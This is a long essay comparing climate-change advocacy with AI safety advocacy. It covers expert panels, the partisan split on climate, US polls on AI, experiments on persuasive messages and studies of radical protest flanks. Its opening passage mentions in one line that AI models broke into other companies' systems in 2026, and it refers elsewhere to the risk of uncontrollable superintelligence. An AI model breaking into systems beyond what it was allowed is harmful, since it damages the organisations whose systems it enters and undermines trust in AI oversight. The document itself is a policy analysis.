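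AI now has two bodies that do part of this work. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It has published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Governments nominate advisers to it but don't approve the text line by line. The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend any. The first was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's mandate is much like the IPCC's, but the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, voted against appointing its members.

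Any body that assessed AI the way the IPCC assesses climate change would have trouble keeping up with the technology. An IPCC assessment takes between five and eight years. The AI Impacts survey came out more than 18 months after respondents answered it, and their answers predate the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

Consensus bodies may also understate danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they associate restraint with objectivity and fear looking alarmist. In 2007, for example, the IPCC left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections because its authors could not agree on how to model them. Readers could easily assume the resulting range covered the worst case. The National Academy's ozone estimates were likewise at their most reassuring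 the year before British scientists reported the hole.

An AI panel would be at least as prone to this problem. Its members could agree on risks that researchers have measured, such as fraud or hacking, but would have to argue over every sentence about loss of control. A text that all 40 accept might give the least space to the largest possible harm. The panel could partly avoid this by publishing the spread of its members' estimates and their reasons. A government would learn more from being told that a quarter of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or higher, and another quarter at 1% or lower, than from a sentence vague enough for both groups to accept.

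## How climate became a party issue, and where AI stands

An expert panel can only advise. In the United States, binding limits on AI would need votes in Congress, and a policy that only one party supports may not outlast the next election. Republicans and Democrats acted together on ozone. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol without a dissenting vote, and President Reagan called it "a monumental achievement". But the two parties now disagree even about the cause of climate change.

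### How far the parties have moved apart

The partisan disagreement is fairly recent. In 1990, more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to spend more on the environment, according to survey data in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* Over the next two decades, Republican support fell sharply, while Democratic support stayed about the same.

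Opinion on warming itself followed a similar course. In 1997 Gallup asked people whether global warming would threaten their way of life during their lifetime, and Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to say yes. The gap had passed 50 points by 2021 and was 56 in 2026. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed rising temperatures mainly on human activity. By 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans did, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

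The Pew Research Center also lets people answer that they are unsure or that there is no solid evidence of warming, so its figures are lower. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that the share blaming human activity rose from 66% in 2016 to 75% in 2026 among Democrats, and from 20% to 21% among Republicans. The gap grew because the Democratic share rose, so most of the Republican shift must have come before 2016. Some of that shift may reflect people changing party rather than changing their minds, since Republicans who worried about the climate had more and more reason to leave.

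Republicans disagree among themselves about climate policy. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% want the country to take part in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48% say the federal government is doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. But in late 2025, only 4% of conservative Republicans called global warming very important to their vote, compared with 65% of liberal Democrats, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*.

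Other countries are less divided. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. In seven of them (Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore) the political left and right gave much the same answers. The American gap between left and right was almost twice as wide as the next largest. France and South Korea also have bitter party politics, so that doesn't explain the American gap. However, people who would recycle more might still disagree about a carbon tax, so the survey may understate the conflict over policy in those places.

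### Gore, the energy tax and Kyoto

Jeffrey Heninger traced the American partisan split in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a report for AI Impacts. He begins with conservative leaders who supported international environmental rules. Reagan's administration did much to create the IPCC, and Margaret Thatcher spoke about climate change at the United Nations in 1989. Reagan and Thatcher both wanted smaller government, so Heninger doubts that this belief alone turned Republicans against climate policy.

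The first alliance formed on the Democratic side. Al Gore had learned about global warming as a student from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study it. As a congressman in the 1980s he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, with partial success. After the drought and fires of 1988, environmental groups made warming a central cause. It suited them because campaigners for forests, energy conservation and clean air could all present their proposals as ways to cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said that saving energy would be the right policy "even if the theory of global warming is wrong". Anyone who suspected that the science was a pretext could cite a remark like that as evidence.

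In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed them. The new administration soon proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, although these also emit very little carbon dioxide. To win votes, the administration exempted particular industries, and others then asked for the same treatment. It eventually settled for a much weaker tax on petrol. The energy tax hurt members of Congress who had supported it in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years. Republicans also won because gun owners had organised against a ban on assault rifles, and because the Republican leader Newt Gingrich had run a national campaign instead of separate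 local ones.

Meanwhile the Global Climate Coalition was gaining allies among conservative think tanks. The Marshall Institute began publishing climate scepticism in 1991, but in 1995 it was still the only one doing so regularly. Others followed in 1996 and 1997. After the Republican victory, congressional committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists, and journalists began to describe the science as an open debate.

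Before the Kyoto summit in 1997, the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that would restrict rich countries but not developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto on the last day to rescue the talks, and the resulting protocol restricted only rich countries. The administration campaigned for it at home anyway. Surveys before and after the campaign found no change in overall support, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans had moved away from it. Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* also left overall opinion unchanged, while producing more activists and more sceptics.

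Heninger thinks the partisan split did the environmental movement a lot of harm. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents have acted alone since, and their successors have undone their work, as with the Paris Agreement. The drop in legislation might only mean that Congress had already passed the obvious laws, though Heninger tried to allow for this by counting major amendments too. One party can still pass a large law by itself, as Democrats did on climate in 2022, but Republicans cut back much of that law three years later.

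### Whether anyone could have prevented it

Heninger mainly argues that environmentalism could have stayed bipartisan if particular people had chosen different allies. A critique written in the style of a conference review, *a review of why did environmentalism become partisan*, finds little support for this. Heninger mostly reaches his explanation by eliminating others, and he doesn't work out what environmentalists should have done instead or what would have followed. The reviewer saw hardly any evidence that congressional Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance in the early 1990s, and complains that the report seems to suggest the movement "could've magicked up a Republican Al Gore".

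The reviewer proposes a different explanation, that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests and were each strong enough to win over a party. They clashed in the 1990s because politicians were proposing policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. This fits the ozone case well, since Du Pont was giving up CFCs by 1988 and neither party had much of an industry to defend. It may also fit the foreign comparison, because only Britain, among the seven places where left and right agreed, extracts much oil or gas.

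Sociologists have put more weight on organised opposition and on party leaders. Heninger's counts of think-tank publications and congressional testimony come from Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap, who argued that conservative think tanks persuaded their side that warming was not a problem. Dunlap later studied Gallup's surveys and found that Democrats and Republicans were following their own party's politicians, according to Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*. Two polls in swing states in 2011 are consistent with this. Republicans and Democrats who knew little about climate change had similar views, and the gap between the parties was wider among the better educated. If Republicans had simply lacked information, the gap should have been narrower among the better educated.

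These explanations are compatible. A company can pay a think tank for arguments that a politician then repeats to voters. Heninger is unsure whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them. He blames the companies and think tanks more than the environmentalists, but focuses on the environmentalists because activists can change only their own behaviour.

He warns against learning too much from a single case. The Republican Party once supported environmental treaties, so a party committed to small government can do so. But the history can't establish that better tactics would have kept that support, because Gore's rise, the energy tax, the industry campaign and Gingrich's victory all came within a few years and their effects can't be separated.

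In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises other movements above all to find allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts, and to keep looking for them even after one party starts to turn hostile. He also advises them to stay out of unrelated disputes, because fewer people agree with a movement about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than about the environment alone. He recommends that they avoid proposing badly designed bills that then fail, and that they work on local issues, where party leaders have often taken no position and unusual partnerships can form.

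Most of this is sensible even if the reviewer is right, since having friends in both parties has little downside. The advice about bills is harder to follow, because the energy tax and Kyoto presumably looked like reasonable gambles to the people who proposed them. If the clash of interests mattered most, AI campaigners should also care more about whether the AI industry unites against them, which it has not done so far, than about which congressional staff they know.

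### What Americans think of AI

Americans of both parties are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Only about half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. These answers show broad support for government action, but the poll did not ask what people would give up for it.

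About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The table sets Gallup's figures on the cause of global warming beside answers about AI from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
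| AI carries a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (2026) | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| AI is bad for society (2026) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI carries a high risk of human extinction (2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI carries a high risk of greater economic inequality (2026) | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (2001) | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (2026) | 90% | 28% | 62 |

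When Heninger wrote his report, he thought AI safety was at the stage climate change had reached in the 1980s. These gaps look more like the climate gaps of 1997 or 2001, after the parties had begun to split. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, and because Americans now divide by party on most subjects, so a 16-point gap means less than it did then. Some Democrats may also be expressing their dislike of President Trump, since 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. A better test will come when a Democrat is president and responsible for the pace of AI.

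People worry much more about jobs than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 73% that it would hack secure computer systems, with majorities in both parties. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

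This seems to conflict with the eight in ten who want AI kept under human control, but that phrase is vague. It could mean preventing a superintelligence from taking over, or having a doctor check a machine's diagnosis. The difference matters for policy because a politician could address most of the public's worries, with measures such as retraining workers or keeping children away from chatbots, and still do nothing to stop a company from building a system it can't control.

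AI also matters less to voters than the polls on concern might suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the November 2026 elections called data centres a major factor in their choice, but not the most important one. The economy and the state of democracy came first in the exit poll (CBS News, 2026).

### The parties after November 2026

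Politicians in both parties have taken up AI. In 2025 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, helped defeat a proposal to suspend state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, helps lead the pro-regulation network Public First.

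Among Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina helps lead her party's House commission on AI and has promised to regulate chatbots. NDTV Profit reports that Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, will join her in the House. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned extinction in his victory speech, complaining that technology bosses build bunkers while they warn of it. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator who sits with the Democrats, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone.

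The 2026 midterms may have begun to divide the parties over AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Many of the winners had campaigned against technology companies. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres a central issue, and Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after promising, among other things, to protect children online. Miller and colleagues report that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, now wants the Democratic majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and that Senator Ed Markey promises to send the companies a large number of subpoenas. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

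If voters take their opinions from party leaders, as Dunlap found on climate, Republican concern should fall as Trump repeats this. It has not collapsed yet. Half of Republicans still say AI is moving too fast, and most of them told CBS News that they didn't want a data centre nearby, even as they voted for Republican candidates. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's talk of beating China had put voters off. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI.

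Data centres could follow the path from local to national politics that Heninger warns about. Residents of all kinds of places have opposed them, and local votes let Republicans oppose them without breaking with their party. But Sanders has used the results to call for a national ban, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes a ban but accepts that communities may turn data centres away. It cautions against reading too much into the votes, because 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules.

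### Whether to build a mass movement

Some campaigners want to organise public unease about AI into a mass movement. The commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that this would probably do more harm than good, partly because its founders would lose control of it. A movement needs a simple demand to repeat for years, but the most useful AI policies change with the technology. If campaigners had rallied people behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, their demand would now be out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so an AI movement would struggle to explain a change in its demands. Its members would probably drift towards easier causes, such as hostility to big companies, and politicians could satisfy them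 with laws that do little for safety.

Leicht also fears that organisers would discredit the support they already have. He thinks senators took the opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. If safety donors had built it, the other side could have called it astroturf, a sponsored campaign posing as a grassroots one. Opponents could also blame policy experts for the wildest protesters' behaviour. He prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child abuse imagery.

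Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If people worried about AI safety stay out of politics, their "concerns will be left out". Extinction already comes last in the polls, so they have little to lose by joining people who care about jobs or data centres. They have not drawn crowds by themselves, and a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 attracted a couple of hundred people at most. Some campaigners also take the veto of SB 1047, a moderate bill, as a sign that careful drafting isn't enough without public pressure.

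In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. Leicht fears this kind of association. The article in Transformer concludes instead that angry people are less dangerous when they have a political organisation to join. One attack isn't enough evidence to tell which view is right.

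The elections weakened Leicht's point about astroturf, because newly elected politicians treated the public's unease as real even though Public First had openly spent tens of millions of dollars. His point about drift looks stronger. Voters were willing to act against data centres, but local bans mostly decide where companies build, and Google has since announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

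Heninger urges AI campaigners to recruit people culturally unlike themselves while keeping their demands few, which could let them build a coalition without taking on every cause its members care about. The polls give some idea of which demands would hold such a coalition together. Majorities in both parties fear hacking and job losses, but the parties are 30 points apart on inequality. McCoy describes the underlying problem as unaccountable billionaires, and Sanders has long campaigned against them. That message may draw large crowds, but a federal bill will need Republican votes in the Senate and, until January 2029, probably Trump's signature. Arguments about hacking, jobs and human control have a better chance of winning both.

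## Experiments on messages and protest

Most advice about which arguments will win over voters is guesswork, but researchers can test some of it by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers. Any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the messages. Psychologists have run such experiments on climate change for more than a decade and recently began running them on AI. Most of these experiments record what people say a few minutes after reading a message, which is weak evidence of how they will vote.

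### Telling people that scientists agree

The best-known climate message says that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In theory, the message raises people's estimate of how much scientists agree, which makes them more likely to believe that warming is real, caused by humans and worrying. Those beliefs then increase their support for public action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* reports all of these changes in an experiment where people answered questions before and after seeing the message.

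A later meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination suggests that messages about scientific agreement change people's estimate of that agreement more than their belief in the science. A single message raised the estimate by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) but raised belief in the scientific fact by only 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 71% of those who didn't, but believed the fact more firmly than just 55% or so. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

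Even this small effect may depend on whether people answer questions before they read the message. In one experiment, people who had not done so showed no significant change in their climate views after reading a consensus message. Answering first may lead people to guess what the researchers hope to see, or to notice a gap between their opinion and the new information. People don't normally fill in a questionnaire before seeing an advertisement, so the effect may not carry over outside experiments.

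The larger problem for AI is that researchers disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and an honest message would have to say so. A second meta-analysis, of 43 articles on scientific uncertainty, found that telling people that experts disagree made their attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, about as much as a consensus message strengthens belief. It did not make the source less credible. Admitting gaps in knowledge, rather than disagreement, slightly increased credibility and had no significant effect on attitudes. Campaigners can therefore say that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, with little risk to their credibility or support. They could also report agreement on narrower points, such as the need for more research on AI safety.

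### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 approaches in an experiment with 59,440 participants. They had asked other researchers for ideas, received 36 proposals and kept the 11 that seemed distinct and practical. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 approaches or to a control group that read a literary passage.

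Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about meat, dairy and emissions. In the last test, which required effort, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed.

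| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer in place and time | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Frightening messages about the consequences | +12.1% |
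| Pages completed for trees (0–8) | None | No gain, and some approaches reduced the number |

The approaches that most increased belief, policy support and sharing all appeared to reduce tree planting. This may be partly because they took the longest to complete, and people who had already spent several minutes writing a letter may have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other approaches, including a consensus message, seemed to increase tree planting. That result is less certain than the main one because it rests partly on comparing quick participants with slow ones, who may also differ in patience.

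The experiment also had limited room to show improvements, because average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and 53% of the control group completed all eight pages. This could hide a benefit, but it can't explain why some approaches made people do less.

In every group, people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees. But the letter raised support and appeared to lower effort, so this correlation doesn't show that raising support raises effort. The two may go together because some people already care more about the environment, and a five-minute exercise doesn't make others care as much. Similarly, polls showing that worried people do more about AI wouldn't show that making people more worried leads them to do more.

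Tree planting is an odd substitute for political action. A voter can support a carbon tax without much effort, and a law doesn't depend on everyone's willingness to search through numbers. The difference matters even more for AI, because private citizens can do little themselves to make a frontier model safer. Climate experiments that measure whether people put pressure on politicians are therefore more useful to AI campaigners.

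### Fear and efficacy

Writers on climate change have long argued over whether frightening messages motivate readers or paralyse them. The 63-country experiment partly supports both sides. Frightening messages made people more willing to share information, even those who mostly doubted climate change. But the messages reduced tree planting, and they lowered support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. A campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them would choose the frightening ones and might never notice these harms.

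In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) looked at political action more directly. They tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured whether people would join climate groups, attend events, sign petitions, give money or support particular politicians. Many of these measures recorded only promises, but participants could also write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered.

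The most reliable message told people that joint action works and feels good. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, helped advance the Inflation Reduction Act, promised readers that acting would make them happier, and asked them to write about their own similar experiences. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Other messages in the same experiment appealed to guilt or anger, and one showed leaders of both parties celebrating a bill, but none was as consistently effective. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred also did well and worked even among Republicans.

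The ten-point gain is the largest for any kind of advocacy, not the average, but it still suggests that people need to believe their effort will matter. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested a different set of 17 approaches on 7,624 Americans. They report that some increased both sharing and climate action without the side effects found in the 63-country study. They measured action by people's stated intentions, such as to eat vegan meals or volunteer, so their result doesn't contradict the disappointing one on trees.

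To copy the efficacy message, an AI campaign would need to describe a success, such as California's SB 53 or the defeat of the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws. No one has yet shown that either has made a dangerous model safer, but the climate message had a similar weakness, because Congress has since cut back much of the law that message presented as a success. The appeal to purity would be harder to adapt. Many Americans feel that national parks are sacred, and a campaign would have to find something AI threatens that they feel as strongly about.

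Experts' predictions about what will work also deserve some doubt. Neither academics nor members of the public accurately predicted how the messages would affect tree planting in the American part of the 63-country experiment.

### Warnings about AI

People's views on AI seem easier to change than their views on climate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard talk and discussion. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Similarly, the climate messages that raised belief in the 63-country experiment usually had the largest effect on people who were unsure.

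The size of the shift is weak evidence of persuasion because the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The question also assumed that nobody would impede AI development. Even allowing for that assumption, 70% is far above the 10% median among AI researchers, and the audience had become more confident as well as more worried. A good talk can evidently move people further from expert opinion, and someone who moves 20 points in an evening might move back after hearing a good sceptic.

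Some critics accept that extinction warnings work but object that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

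The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the best evidence for distraction: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

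This is fairly good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators and journalists, who have limited time. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. Critics who accuse companies of changing the subject are mostly concerned with the attention of legislators and journalists. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't vary who gave the warning, so their results don't show whether people trust a chief executive as much as an independent scientist.

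People in every condition of the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think campaigners should emphasize present harms. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They say concern rises when a message is about losing a job, damaged relationships or mental health, and they support this with their own message tests. Two of them work for Seismic, whose polling also put extinction last among the public's worries, so the two findings are not fully independent.

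They are probably right about which messages worry more people. But a message about jobs may produce pressure for a law about jobs without producing support for limits on frontier AI. That support is worth measuring directly, because in the climate experiments the best message for one outcome was never the best for another. Extinction warnings may have a smaller audience but suit that audience better. The people most likely to write to a senator about superintelligence are those who have already heard about the danger and believe it.

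### Radical groups and moderate ones

Protesters who block roads or break windows are usually unpopular, but their admirers often argue that they make moderate campaigners look reasonable. When radicals change the level of support for moderates, sociologists call it a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates gain by contrast and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

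Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, looked for the effect in two experiments. In the second, 1,656 Americans read about an invented climate group. Some read that the group held peaceful marches, and others that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The group's aim also varied, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years to ending all use of fossil fuels within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that lobbied, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

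Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone throwers and 69 among those who had read about the marchers. Willingness to attend one of its events or sign its petition rose from 49 to 53. In the first experiment, which involved 1,116 people and invented animal rights groups, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both gains in support are about a seventh of a standard deviation, and neither depended on which party people favoured. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times the moderates' gain. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment.

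Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments show that moderates do better beside stone throwers than beside marchers, but not that they do better than they would alone.

*The Radical Flank* (2024) found a less consistent pattern using invented newspaper articles about wholly peaceful, wholly violent and mixed movements. Among 485 people who read about a British campaign for sustainable food at a university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates, measured by people's intentions to take part and donate. Among 455 who read about American protests against fracking, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

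In both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but a radical aim had no significant effect on that support. Six survey experiments in *Centrist by Comparison* suggest that aims can matter. People who heard an extreme policy proposal saw mainstream proposals on the same side as more centrist and supported them more. The results may differ because Simpson and colleagues studied support for organisations rather than policies. People may judge a group by what its members do, but judge a bill by comparing it with other bills. If so, calls to prohibit superintelligence could make a law on testing and incident reports look modest, even if they do little to increase support for the groups that want such a law.

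### A real protest on a motorway

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and identified with it more. The probability of seeing a link this clear by chance was 0.4% for support and 0.7% for identification, though these figures don't measure how large the link was.

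The study's results match those of the American experiments, though a survey around a real protest and an experiment using an invented story could easily have given opposite answers. In the experiments, the researchers randomly chose who read about the stone throwers, so the tactics must have caused the difference. Nobody chose who would hear about the M25 protest, and people who follow climate news were more likely to notice it and perhaps also more likely to warm to Friends of the Earth. A commenter raised this problem in the discussion of *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, which covers an earlier survey on the same group. Comparing only people who had been equally concerned about climate change beforehand would help, but it would leave small samples.

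The COP27 climate summit coincided with the M25 protest. Ostarek and colleagues thought news coverage of the summit explained most of a rise in support for climate policies between their two surveys. People who watched more news that fortnight would have seen both the summit and the protest, so some of their goodwill towards Friends of the Earth could also have come from the summit.

The invented stories have the opposite weakness. Participants read about both groups within minutes, so the contrast is easy to see, and Simpson and colleagues concede that this probably favours a positive effect. After a few weeks, a reader might remember only that climate activists throw stones. The stories also left out the opponents. In a real dispute, hostile politicians and newspapers try to persuade the public that the radicals and moderates are the same people, which Simpson and colleagues expect to weaken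 the effect or even reverse it. Moderates may also publicly condemn the radicals, which the researchers expect to strengthen it.

The tactics also differed, since blocking a motorway is disruptive but peaceful, unlike throwing bottles at cars. The two kinds of study agree despite having such different flaws, which modestly supports a positive effect. A later analysis of media coverage and opinion surveys was less conclusive about whether Just Stop Oil had helped the climate movement, but it found no sign that the protests had turned the public against cutting emissions.

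These results don't justify hoping that militant protest will help AI safety. Leicht fears that opponents will blame policy experts for what the wildest protesters do, which would be a negative flank effect, and AI companies and their political allies have the money to encourage that association. People also have to know of a moderate group before they can prefer it. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, but most voters probably couldn't name an organisation that works on AI safety.

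## What climate campaigns achieved and which methods carry over

Forecasts of how hot the world will get have come down since governments met in Paris in 2015, and some of the methods behind that change may be worth copying. People who cite climate change as a warning about AI tend to assume that the climate movement failed, and they are partly right, because emissions have not clearly begun to fall. If the movement did fail, it matters less whether militant protest helped it.

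### The fall in projected warming

According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming this century when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. UNEP's October 2026 estimate is 2.8°C under present policies, which is 0.2–0.7°C lower. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives an earlier figure of around 4°C, which would make the fall about 1.2°C. Nobody can settle which baseline is right, because each was a guess about how much coal the world would burn.

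Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by researchers who rate governments' policies, projects almost the same warming as UNEP does on the world's current path.

| Projected warming by 2100 | Present policies | Current pledges kept |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

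Small changes in these figures mean little. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* points out that a third of the drop between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in UNEP's method. The pledge figure then rose in 2026. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributes the rise to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker thinks overall progress stalled five years ago, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out.

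In its 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP credits both policy and technology but doesn't say how much each contributed. It finds that wind and solar power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuels grew more slowly than people expected ten years ago, and that climate policies have had "real effects". Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports that renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as forecast since 2015, and solar capacity seven times as fast.

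Estimates of how much climate policy has cut emissions differ widely. The IPCC's 2022 report cites one calculation that climate laws had cut emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, roughly a tenth of the world's total. Adding up studies of individual taxes and regulations gave at least 1.8 billion. In 2024 Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries, looking for sudden drops in emissions after a new policy. They found 63 large drops, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Their method would miss policies that worked gradually, so the true effect is probably larger.

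Dividing the credit between policy and clean technology may also be a mistake, since policy is a large part of why that technology became cheap. Climate campaigns and the governments they influenced have probably prevented several tenths of a degree of warming, which is a real achievement but far less than those governments promised.

### Temperature limits and computing thresholds

Campaigners wanted a limit such as 1.5°C because it makes a vague duty specific. Every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, so anyone who accepts a limit can calculate how much more the world may emit. For 1.5°C, the allowance from 2026 onwards was 130 billion tonnes, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. At the present rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world will use that up in a little over three years.

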